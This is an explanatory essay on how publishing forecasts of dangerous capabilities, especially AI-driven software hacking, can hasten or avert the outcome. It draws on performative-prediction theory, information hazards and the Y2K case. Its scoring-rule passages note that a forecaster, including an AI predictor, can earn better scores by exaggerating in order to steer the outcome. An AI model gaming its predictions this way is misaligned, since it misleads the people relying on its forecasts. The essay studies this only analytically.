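# When publicising a capability forecast speeds up or prevents the predicted outcome

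## What is a capability forecast, and how can publishing one change what happens?

A capability forecast is a statement that some actor or technology will probably be able to do a given thing by a given time. Suppose a research institute announces that AI systems will soon find flaws in software cheaply. In response, software makers may start repairing their code, criminals may try AI tools they had ignored, and competing AI laboratories may hurry to build such a system first.

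Publishing a forecast of a dangerous capability can therefore change what happens. Anyone deciding whether to publish one has to consider whether it will hasten the danger, help people reduce it, or quite possibly both.

### Forecasts, demonstrations and instructions

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a capability forecast in May 2025. The centre judged it "highly likely" that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber intrusions up to 2027, mostly by improving methods that attackers already used. Tech Monitor reported that a minister, Pat McFadden, presented the document as a newly declassified intelligence assessment, so officials had the forecast before the public did. Criminals and rivals can react to a forecast only after it is published.

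A company can forecast the capabilities of its own products. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI (2025) reported its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into prepared systems. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI followed these measurements with a forecast, writing that it expected upcoming models to continue on the same path.

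A rise from 27% to 76% is not enough for a hospital or a bank to know what an attacker can now do to it. For that, a forecaster needs a capability threshold, which is a defined level of ability at which a new kind of harm or use becomes possible. OpenAI calls one such level "high" cyber risk. Reuters' *OpenAI warns upcoming AI models may pose “high” cybersecurity risk* (2025) explained that a model at that level might write working attacks on unrepaired flaws in well-defended systems, or help with complex intrusions into companies and industrial sites.

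Lead time is the time between a forecast's publication and when attackers gain the capability. If the institute publishes in January and criminals have a working tool the following January, defenders had twelve months, regardless of the date the institute predicted. Publishing the forecast can shorten the lead time if it prompts someone to develop the capability sooner.

Some publications are borderline forecasts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task AI models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models beat that trend. The institute wrote that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction" and that its evidence could not show when models would reach any capability threshold. It also told organisations to invest in security now. Readers can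 extend a curve for themselves, so a published trend probably affects them much as a forecast would.

A demonstration differs from a forecast because it proves that the capability already exists. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes how he took six hours to find a critical flaw in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use, with the help of two free AI models. Instructions also save the reader the work of finding out how to do it. An attacker who reads only a forecast learns that an effort may succeed, but still has to do the work.

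AI is narrowing the gap between a hint and a set of instructions, at least for single flaws. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw well before the public fix, when the developer had only a rough idea of what it involved. The forecast "AI will soon find flaws cheaply" is far less specific than that hint because it names no program. A forecast that named the software and the type of mistake would be much closer to it.

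### The terms of computer security

A flaw, which specialists usually call a "vulnerability", is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its owner never meant to allow. An exploit is a working method, often a piece of code, for using the flaw to gain access. Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* compares exploits to lockpicks. Making one could take an experienced professional weeks or months, and AI models can now do it in hours.

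A patch is a software maker's repair for a flaw. It protects nobody until the people who run the software install it, and meanwhile attackers can study it to find the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a patch exists, so called because defenders have had zero days to fix it. Hardening is any change made in advance that makes a system or society harder to attack, such as installing patches or retiring an old system that nobody can patch.

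Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes only after allowing time for a fix. Researchers did this with flaws they found in 2026 in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites. *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, reports that PHP's maintainers learned of the flaws in August and released a fix after working on it for two months. Even so, Amazon saw somebody trying to exploit the flaws four days before they became public.

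Defenders also got 18 hours' notice that the PHP patch was coming, so they could install it quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, an accidentally released video then let outsiders with AI tools work out the exploit. This is a small version of the same problem, because defenders and attackers were reading the same warning, although the notice concerned one existing flaw and did not forecast a new capability.

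The offence-defence balance partly determines whether such a warning helps attackers or defenders more. Scholars of international relations use the term for how easy it is to attack relative to defending. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply it to how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers compared with defenders. For example, the details of a software flaw let a programmer fix it, whereas the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help others defend against one. For a forecast, the balance depends on many things, including how fast defenders can act and whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway.

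### Arrival and harm

Asking whether a forecast made things worse conflates two outcomes: arrival (when the capability exists) and harm (how much damage people do with it).

A capability can grow a lot without a proportional rise in damage, partly because defenders use the same tools as attackers. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Google report that monthly disclosures of software flaws roughly doubled over the first half of 2026, while attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws. These figures are second-hand, and even a small share can do serious harm, since one flaw in a widely used program can expose thousands of sites. The editorial also describes a defensive tool that Microsoft tested on Linux, which took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw.

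A capability can reach different groups on different dates, and lead time runs until attackers get it. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit critical flaws on its own, and that the company held back its release. Anthropic having the model did not give criminals the same capability. The article puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, about 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

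Publishing a forecast can bring a capability's arrival forward and still reduce harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. The example covers the 36 months after the institute could first announce its forecast. If the institute stays silent, criminals get a working tool in month 24 and break into 100 organisations a month from then on, making 1,200 break-ins. If it publishes, competing laboratories hurry and criminals get the tool six months sooner, in month 18. But software makers have spent those 18 months repairing code, so the criminals manage only 30 break-ins a month, or 540 in total, which is less than half as many.

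Publication could easily have done harm instead. If the makers had done less and criminals had managed 80 break-ins a month, the total would have been 1,440. The break-even rate is about 67 a month, so hardening has to prevent a third of the monthly break-ins to make up for attacks starting six months earlier. Over 60 months it would have to prevent only a seventh, because those six months would be a smaller share of the total. This arithmetic leaves out the repairs that makers would begin in the silent case once attacks started. With those repairs included, hardening after publication would have to prevent more break-ins to break even.

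### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates it with the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms more depositors, and the bank fails because even a sound bank cannot pay everybody at once. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, notes that this story is a fictitious parable. Merton contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict about it.

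Merton's definition requires the prophecy to be false at first. The bank was solvent and collapsed only because people believed it would. Capability forecasts often don't meet that condition. The institute may be right that AI will find flaws cheaply, and publishing the forecast may only make that happen sooner. A wider definition suits such forecasts better, under which a forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely or earlier, whether or not the forecast was true to begin with.

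A self-defeating forecast is one whose publication makes the predicted outcome less likely or delays it. Merton calls this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote but does not pursue it. In an old example, the biblical Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, its inhabitants repent, and the city survives.

A forecast can be self-fulfilling about one outcome and self-defeating about another, so each label applies to a particular outcome rather than to the whole forecast. In the 36-month example, the institute's announcement was self-fulfilling about the capability's arrival, because laboratories hurried, and self-defeating about harm, because software makers repaired their code.

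Merton also saw why such effects are hard to detect afterwards. The prophet will point to the course of events as proof of having been right all along. A successful warning has the opposite trouble, since the disaster never comes and the forecaster looks like an alarmist. In both cases a record of hits and misses cannot settle what publication did. For that one has to estimate what would have happened had the forecaster kept quiet, and nobody observes that directly. (Whether a forecaster can allow for readers' reactions in advance and still publish an accurate number is a separate problem.)

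### Information hazards

True information can cause harm, just as a false rumour about a sound bank can. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Several of his types of hazard are relevant to forecasts. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and proof that somebody has built one encourages others to try. An attention hazard arises when publicity points people to an already public option they had overlooked.

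A capability forecast usually contains little data, so the main risk is probably that it draws attention to the capability. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm has to search through countless methods, most of which work badly. When defenders publicly agree on which methods frighten them most, they narrow that search. Trying to hide an idea is also risky, because an adversary who notices may conclude that the idea is valuable.

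Bostrom's concept deliberately excludes false information, but a mistaken forecast can start a race just as a correct one can. He also catalogues ways in which information does harm, but does not establish how common those harms are or how they compare with the benefits.

### Four routes from publication to outcome

A published forecast may prompt defenders to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "sounding the alarm" and point out that it is redundant where defenders already know of the danger. If the forecast tells them something new, software makers can search their own code for flaws before criminals do, and customers can replace systems that nobody maintains. These preparations can reduce the harm a capability does, but may not affect whether or when it arrives. They are also slow. According to the Times Leader editorial, many organisations take 30 to 60 days to fix a critical flaw,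 and one study found that companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

A published forecast may alert attackers to a capability. For example, a criminal group that has relied on stolen passwords might read that AI will soon find software flaws cheaply, and begin testing models. If the forecast gave the group the idea, attackers get the capability sooner and harm rises, but if the group would have begun that month anyway, the forecast changed nothing.

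A forecast may lead rivals to speed up even if they wish no one harm. A laboratory that believes a competitor is close to a valuable capability has reason to move faster, which gives the competitor reason to do the same. Merton describes the same loop between two nations that think war is inevitable. Each answers the other's "defensive" moves with its own, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to create it. Bostrom adds that if secrecy can keep a country's weapons research only about one generation ahead of its enemy's, faster research may not widen the lead and may just bring both countries more destructive weapons sooner. When a capability forecast sets off this kind of race, it mostly changes when the capability arrives, and it leaves defenders less time to prepare.

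Actors may also agree on restraint. Merton's depositors would have kept their money in the bank if each could have trusted the others to do the same. Laboratories in a race are in a similar position, and a forecast they all accept could give them a reason to agree on limits, if each can check that the others comply. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview is a weaker example, because one company acted alone and was responding to a capability it already had.

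The routes interfere with each other. Attackers can study the patches that makers release in response to a forecast, and a laboratory that rushes ahead leaves less time to negotiate. One organisation can also be on more than one route. When OpenAI warned of "high" cyber risk in December 2025, it was competing to build the models it warned about and, Reuters reported, investing in tools to help defenders audit code and patch flaws.

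## Can a public forecast stay accurate once people act on it?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could publish accurate forecasts of an economy, because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so change the result. But Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that, under one main condition, there is a number a forecaster can publish that will come true even though people respond to it. Herbert Simon proved the same in a paper on election forecasts that year.

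### Reaction functions

A reaction function R gives the actual probability of an outcome for each probability p that the forecaster might publish. A public forecast is accurate if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the research institute that forecasts AI hacking privately puts the chance of a serious wave of break-ins next year at 60%. Software makers repair more code when the published figure is higher, so the actual chance after the institute publishes p is R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. If it publishes 60%, the actual chance falls to 30%, half the forecast. If it publishes 30%, makers repair less code and the actual chance is 45%, so the forecast is too low. The only accurate forecast it can publish is 40%, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

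Unlike the forecast of harm above, a forecast that a capability will arrive may make the outcome more likely. Suppose the institute privately estimates a 20% chance that some laboratory will build an automated hacking tool this year, but laboratories hurry when they read that the tool is close, so publishing a forecast of p makes the chance R(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p. Publishing 20% raises the chance to 34%. The published figure matches the resulting chance only at about 67%, so publishing an accurate forecast would more than triple the chance of the outcome the institute feared.

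For a single probability, the proof that an accurate figure exists is short. If the institute publishes 0%, the actual chance can't be lower, and if it publishes 100%, the actual chance can't be higher. So if R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, the published and actual chances must be equal for at least one published figure. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result from topology.

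Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find the accurate figure, a forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If software makers reacted only half as strongly, R would be 0.6 − 0.25p and the accurate figure would be 48%. Publishing 40% would then leave a 50% chance of break-ins. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in his model of an economy under uncertainty, an accurate public prediction may not exist at all unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

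Continuity can fail too. Suppose the government orders emergency repairs whenever the published chance of break-ins is 50% or more, and that the risk is 80% without the order and 20% with it. Any forecast below 50% leaves the risk at 80%, and any forecast of 50% or more lowers it to 20%, so no forecast can be accurate. If thousands of companies each had their own trigger, some at 10% and others at 70%, the jumps would mostly average out. A single decision-maker with a single trigger is a harder case, and it isn't unusual. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold.

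Perdomo shows that a forecaster facing such a jump can still be right on average by choosing the forecast at random. The institute could toss a coin between publishing 49% and 50%. The published figures would average 49.5%. The actual risk would be 80% half the time and 20% the other half, for an average of 50%. A slightly weighted coin would close the gap. But each forecast would be off by about 30 points. A school that makes thousands of predictions may be able to accept errors that large, but an institute that publishes one forecast of one event gains very little from being right on average.

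If the two values are swapped, the chance is 20% when the published figure is below 50% and 80% otherwise. This could happen if laboratories start crash programmes once a respected forecaster calls a capability likely. Either 20% or 80% would then be accurate if published, so the institute can't choose between them on accuracy, and its choice determines which of the two the chance will be.

### What happens when a forecaster keeps updating

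A forecaster who doesn't know the reaction function might publish a figure, see what happens, correct the figure and publish again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this procedure for machine-learning models in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. A model is performatively stable if fitting a new model to the data produced after people react to it gives the same model.

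Whether the forecast settles down after repeated updates depends on sensitivity, or how far the distribution of outcomes moves for each unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues write sensitivity as ε and prove that repeated refitting converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here γ measures how sharply the forecaster's loss (the penalty for error) curves as the model changes, and β measures how much a change in the data can change the slope of that loss. For a single probability with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is met if a one-point change in the published figure moves the actual chance by less than one point.

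The table starts with a first forecast. Each later forecast is the actual chance that the previous forecast produced, rounded to a whole percentage.

| Reaction function | Successive forecasts | Accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 − 0.5p | 60, 30, 45, 38, 41 | 40 |
| 0.2 + 0.7p | 20, 34, 44, 51, 55 | 67 |
| 0.88 − 1.2p | 50, 28, 54, 23, 61 | 40 |
| 80% if p is below 50%, otherwise 20% | 80, 20, 80, 20, 80 | none |

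If the risk is 0.88 − 1.2p, an accurate forecast exists, but repeated updates swing further and further from it because each one-point change in the forecast moves the risk by 1.2 points in the opposite direction. Updating can also settle on different forecasts depending on where it starts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and gives a formula for the risk under which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. Under that formula, a newspaper that starts at 55% and keeps correcting its forecast drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 65% drifts up to 90%.

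*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, just past the point where convergence fails, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists expect no fast method. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the weak-influence conditions behind the older theorems "patently false in practice", because doctors and teachers often act on thresholds. They show that a forecaster who can choose at random among several models can reach stability however people react. Their method needs far fewer trial releases than earlier ones, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

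The method still needs trial releases, which is awkward for capability forecasts because a dangerous capability arrives only once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, also note that the basic theory is "stateless", meaning that the same forecast always produces the same reaction, however often the forecaster has published it. That assumption doesn't hold for software makers, who don't put flaws back into repaired code when the next forecast is lower. The convergence results probably apply better to something like a yearly estimate of fraud than to a single warning about a new kind of attack.

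Even where a stable forecast exists, it need not be the best one to publish. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, the stable forecast is about 72.2%, which matches the actual chance exactly. But a forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error should publish 75%. The actual chance is then 72.5%, so the forecast is too high, but publishing it has made the coin slightly more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error in this way "steering", as opposed to "learning".

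The gain in that example is tiny. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best-scoring models stay close together when sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved. Perdomo later built a case where the two are far apart. In it, the actual chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one percentage point below any higher forecast. Random forecasts close to 50% pass essentially every test of accuracy, but their average squared error is about 0.25. A forecaster who published 0% or 100% would have an error of 0.01.

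"Best" could also mean least harmful. With R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, publishing 100% would leave a 10% risk of break-ins, whereas the accurate forecast leaves 40%. But the institute would be exaggerating, and readers who caught it would react less to its next warning. (Whether effect should ever outweigh accuracy belongs to the wider decision of what to publish.)

### Why scores count against a successful warning

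Organisations often grade forecasters with a scoring rule. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the published probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. The proof of this assumes that the forecast does not influence the event.

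A successful warning violates that assumption. If the institute publishes 80% and no break-ins follow, its penalty is 0.64, while a rival who said 20% gets 0.04. The institute's penalty is the same whether the danger never existed or the warning removed it.

The example with the government's 50% trigger is worse. If the institute publishes 80%, the government acts, the risk falls to 20%, and the institute's average penalty is 0.52. If it publishes 20%, the government does nothing, the risk stays at 80%, and the average penalty is again 0.52. The scores are the same even though the first forecast led the government to cut the risk by three quarters and the second left it unchanged.

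Scoring rules can even favour forecasters who make things worse. In the race example, where R(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p, the accurate forecast of 67% has an average penalty of 0.22. Announcing that the tool is certain to arrive raises the actual chance to 90%, so that forecast has an average penalty of only 0.10. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper scoring rules do not deter this sort of manipulation.

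Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for smooth reaction functions drawn at random under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate (forecasts of complete certainty aside). In their simulations of a simple invented setting, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast's influence has a known limit, they can design a scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as one likes. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, so the method won't work for a question such as "in which year will criminals have this tool?"

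### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the outcome expected if people take some action and the outcome expected if they don't. The UN climate panel, for instance, projects temperatures for different levels of pollution. No single number was accurate in the example with the government's trigger, but the institute could publish "80% without emergency repairs, 20% with them". Both of those numbers are accurate whatever the government decides.

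*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised Covid example in which policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. Any single forecast is wrong, but a conditional forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is correct. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* adds that conditional forecasts let scientists give a frightening figure for inaction without pretending to expect inaction. It also suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk may come from people assuming different responses by companies and governments without saying so.

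The remedy works only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the stated action. Boeken and colleagues prove that this requirement is both necessary and sufficient when one knows only which things influence which. Capability forecasts often violate it. The institute's announcement may prompt emergency repairs but also give a criminal group the idea of trying AI tools, raising the risk with repairs from 20% to 35%. The institute could add conditions about what criminals and rival laboratories do, but it often can't observe those actions, even afterwards.

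Nobody can check the forecast for the option that wasn't chosen, either. If the government orders the repairs, the 80% figure is never tested. The institute could have written 30% or 99% without affecting its score.

This matters most when officials use the forecast to choose what to do. Suppose repairs would cut the risk from 95% to 50%. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25 if the repairs go ahead, because a 50% event is hard to predict, and only about 0.05 if they don't. So a forecaster who cares about the score has a reason to say that repairs are useless. If officials believe this, they won't make the repairs, so no one will find out the claim was false.

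*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes two known ways around this problem. Officials can choose at random, giving every option some chance, so that the forecast for any option might be tested. Or they can let the forecaster pick the action and pay in proportion to how good the outcome is. The paper itself proposes having several forecasters compete against each other. Random choice is hard to imagine here, since no government would randomly leave a power grid undefended to keep its forecasters honest. Competition looks more practical, though it can't show what would have happened if officials had chosen differently.

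Boeken and colleagues note that some Covid forecasters avoided this problem by forecasting only a short way ahead, before new policies could have much effect. A capability forecast over a similarly short period would be easy to score, but it would give defenders almost no lead time.

### The year 2000 bug

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so computers running them might treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned through the 1990s of failures in banks, power stations and government offices, and organisations everywhere began repairing their systems. When the date arrived, almost nothing went wrong. The case is a useful test because everyone knew the deadline and countries prepared to very different degrees. However, it only tests whether publicity helps people prevent an outcome, not whether it speeds one up, because the date was fixed.

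*A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments*, a comparison of the United States and Russia, puts the worldwide cost of Y2K at about $500 billion. The failures were small by comparison. Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) mentions minor problems at two Spanish nuclear reactors and faulty credit card transactions, and The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* adds an American spy satellite out of action for a few days.

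Officials in charge of the Y2K response credited the repairs. The director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, said that millions of officials and technicians had "averted that crisis" (USINFO, 2000). The UK government reported that the hard work had paid off. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin argues instead that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. Both accounts are consistent with how little went wrong on New Year's Day.

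Sceptics therefore pointed to countries that had done little. Investment Executive named Italy, Russia, Cuba and Thailand, all of which fared about as well as countries that had spent heavily. This was a surprise, because governments had warned travellers away from Italy and Russia and withdrawn non-essential embassy staff, as Quiggin recalls in *Y2K*. In a press report reproduced by the Cult Education Institute, Maggie Parent, who represented Morgan Stanley in an international banking group on the bug, said the question was "plaguing all of us".

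One of several replies from defenders of the effort was that poorer countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke, as The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued. According to E-Commerce Times, the international centre had predicted only moderate effects before the rollover, partly because most infrastructure made limited use of digital controls, so this explanation was not simply made up afterwards. However, it fits Russia better than Italy.

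The CFO replied that large companies in Italy and Spain had in fact acted and that the governments had merely been less public about it. Outsiders doubted this at the time. Computerworld quoted an analyst who called it "ridiculous" that the two countries, seriously behind six months earlier, were suddenly ready. Either they had done more than the experts knew or they had needed to do less. Records of preparation were also unreliable. Umpleby reports a consultant's observation that managers often counted a system as "done" once they had signed a contract to repair it. Some organisations may therefore have been less ready than they looked, which further weakens the comparison between countries.

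John Koskinen, who led the American government's preparations, replied that late starters had learned from early ones, in remarks that the Co-Intelligence Institute reproduces. After about a year of testing, engineers found that lifts did not have the problem, so nobody who began later needed to worry about them. In mid-1999 an American industry association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure listing the few systems in chemical plants that were at risk. If Italian firms used such findings, Italy benefited from the warning while spending a fraction of what early starters did.

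Koskinen's reply is plausible, but it also partly supports Quiggin. If a short list of critical systems was enough for a late starter, the early testing was very valuable but much of the blanket checking elsewhere was not. The warning could have prevented serious failures even though most of the money was wasted. Umpleby gives one reason spending may have been too high. The manager of a large British project privately expected small effects but kept that to himself, because he needed his superiors to stay worried enough to support the work.

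Better evidence comes from organisations that did nothing in countries that otherwise prepared. The consultancy Gartner had suggested that around 30% of failures would occur before 2000, so its forecast could be partly tested in 1999. Quiggin notes that no serious incidents appeared that year, which led some people to predict, correctly, that even unprepared schools and businesses would be fine. Forecasters had expected small firms to fail in large numbers, but that did not happen, so the danger to small organisations was probably exaggerated. This is much weaker evidence about banks and power companies, which had more complicated systems and, in the English-speaking countries, had mostly repaired them in time.

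## What decides whether defenders or attackers gain from a forecast?

Most dangerous capabilities appeal to attackers, who can read a public forecast as easily as defenders can. The year 2000 bug was different because nobody was trying to make it worse.

Shevlane and Dafoe set out the factors that decide whether defenders or attackers gain more from a piece of scientific research. Their framework needs some changes to fit forecasts, because forecasts rarely contain a method.

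### Would attackers have known anyway?

The first factor on Shevlane and Dafoe's list is counterfactual possession, which means that an attacker would have gained the knowledge without the publication. If attackers would have discovered it themselves or heard it from one another, publishing it does little extra harm. Researchers sometimes also justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that excuse and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want their whole field to make.

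A forecast is a belief about the future, which is much easier to pick up than a method. Criminals who follow the news have probably heard that AI models are getting better at hacking, so they learn almost nothing from another forecast that they will. They would learn more from the forecast of a company that has tested an unreleased model, because outsiders could not have worked it out.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why large companies are often in this position. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let more people reach an existing level of performance, but also let the biggest spenders reach new levels first. A dangerous capability therefore tends to appear at a few companies and spread to others later. If one of those companies publishes a forecast,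 criminals learn early about a capability that cheaper computing would probably have given them anyway.

Attackers also have to understand and apply what they read. For research, this depends on whether they can follow it, how much money, equipment and further knowledge they need, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack, for example by studying a detector to learn how to evade it. A forecast is easy to understand from a headline but hard to apply. It reaches many people who would never open a research paper, but most of them can't use it.

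Shevlane and Dafoe combine these two factors in what they call a "Goldilocks zone". The attackers who gain most from a publication are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Which attackers fall in this zone depends on the type of knowledge. Ready-made exploit code extends it to "script kiddies", people with little skill who run other people's tools. An insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had extends it to very capable attackers, because even they would not have found it alone.

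Lohn (2025), a study of how AI may change cyber conflict, describes several kinds of attacker. Nation states have large teams and some of the most advanced hacking capabilities, criminal organisations can be fairly large and skilled, and thrill seekers mostly rely on tools that others have made public. If a research institute forecasts that AI will soon find software flaws cheaply, organised criminals with some money and a few engineers are the likeliest to change their plans. Intelligence agencies have probably reached their own view already, and thrill seekers will wait for a finished tool.

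For a forecast, though, the upper edge of the zone depends on attention as well as skill. A group may be able to work out that a weapon is feasible but never have considered it. A headline about the weapon might help such a group a lot, even though the group would gain little from a textbook it could have written itself.

### What an attacker can learn from a forecast

A forecast can tell an attacker that something is possible, that it is worth trying, or when it is due.

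News that something is possible can narrow a search. In *AV/FW Adoption Sudies*, a mailing-list post about how people find software flaws, Kletnieks (2004) pointed out that a rumour of a flaw in a named component gives both attackers and defenders a place to look, even if that flaw doesn't exist. He wondered how many bugs people had found in Windows because a Microsoft executive testified that it contained a flaw too dangerous to publish. A forecast that names no program can still persuade someone that searching for flaws with an AI model will succeed.

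News that a capability is worth trying is what Bostrom described as an attention hazard. The standard example is a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, who wrote that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simply they could be made. That concern was enough to interest him, even though his enemies had not taught him a method.

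The memo is good evidence that public worry can bring an option to a group's attention. It doesn't prove that the worry caused any harm, because nobody has established that al-Qaeda ever carried out a biological attack. The group might also have thought of biological weapons without the warnings, since terrorists had other reasons to consider unconventional weapons after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. Zawahiri was trying to persuade a colleague, so he may not have given an accurate history of his own ideas. We also can't learn from one memo how many other groups heard the same warnings and ignored them, or how the warnings affected defence.

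Defenders can use the date a capability is expected as a deadline, but its effect on attackers is less obvious. A gang that expects a cheap hacking tool within a year may hire people to use it, which would bring attacks forward, or it may drop its own expensive project and wait, which would delay them.

Officials have long argued about these effects. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) quotes an American state official on the constant controversy between colleagues who are sure that "we will give terrorists ideas" and those who think terrorists probably have the ideas already. *Protecting Sensitive Information* takes the first view and argues that experts should refrain from publishing risk assessments and imaginative accounts of possible attacks, and that they can do so without legal limits on speech.

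*Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) makes the opposite case about threat models, which are documents that list how someone might attack a product. It argues that dedicated attackers draw up such lists themselves, and that if publishing one would help them, the product probably has a flaw that its maker should repair. This argument works well for a software company that can repair its own product, but poorly for a city that has just read about a new way to spread disease.

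### What defenders can do with a warning

What defenders would have known without the forecast matters too, and in computer security they often know less than attackers. Attackers may learn of a system's problems long before most of its defenders do, a reason to distrust secrecy that *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) models with game theory. This seems likely for AI hacking, where criminals have a strong incentive to test new models and a hospital's IT staff are busy with other work. In such cases a public forecast mostly informs defenders. Attackers are less likely to have this head start with a weapon that none of them has thought of yet.

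Who gains also depends on how many more people will work on a solution. A paper that describes an attack gives them a technical problem to solve. A forecast gives them a reason to start and perhaps an argument for funding, but it does not identify the line of code a software maker needs to change. But a forecaster can publish before anyone has a result to put in a paper, so defenders get more time.

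Having more people work on a problem helps only if it has a solution. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is fundamental or superficial, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. Even a good solution may be hard to spread. A website's owner can change its code centrally, but someone has to visit each door to replace its lock.

Software flaws are the easiest case because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so coordinated disclosure will often help defenders more than attackers.

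Weaknesses in master-key systems are hard to fix. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He saw no complete remedy except replacing the whole system with locks that have no master key, which is expensive and inconvenient. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

For pathogens, whether defenders or attackers gain depends on the disease. Publishing research on a virus may help defenders if scientists can develop a treatment in reasonable time, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, such as HIV, which still has no vaccine.

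Nuclear weapons are the worst case for publication, as the centrifuge design showed. But Shevlane and Dafoe add that such weapons can deter an attacker who fears retaliation.

Some of the answers in these examples change if a forecast is published instead of the research. Suppose a locksmith in 1990 had predicted that somebody would soon work out how to copy master keys, without explaining how. With enough warning, building owners could have switched to different locks when the old ones next needed replacing, at little extra cost, and avoided an expensive emergency replacement. A forecast about pathogens might justify better ventilation and disease monitoring, which help against many diseases, even though nobody could tell from it which vaccine to make. A forecast that a rival will have a nuclear bomb still provides no defence against one, but it can prompt negotiations, export controls or,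 as with the atomic bomb, a competing programme.

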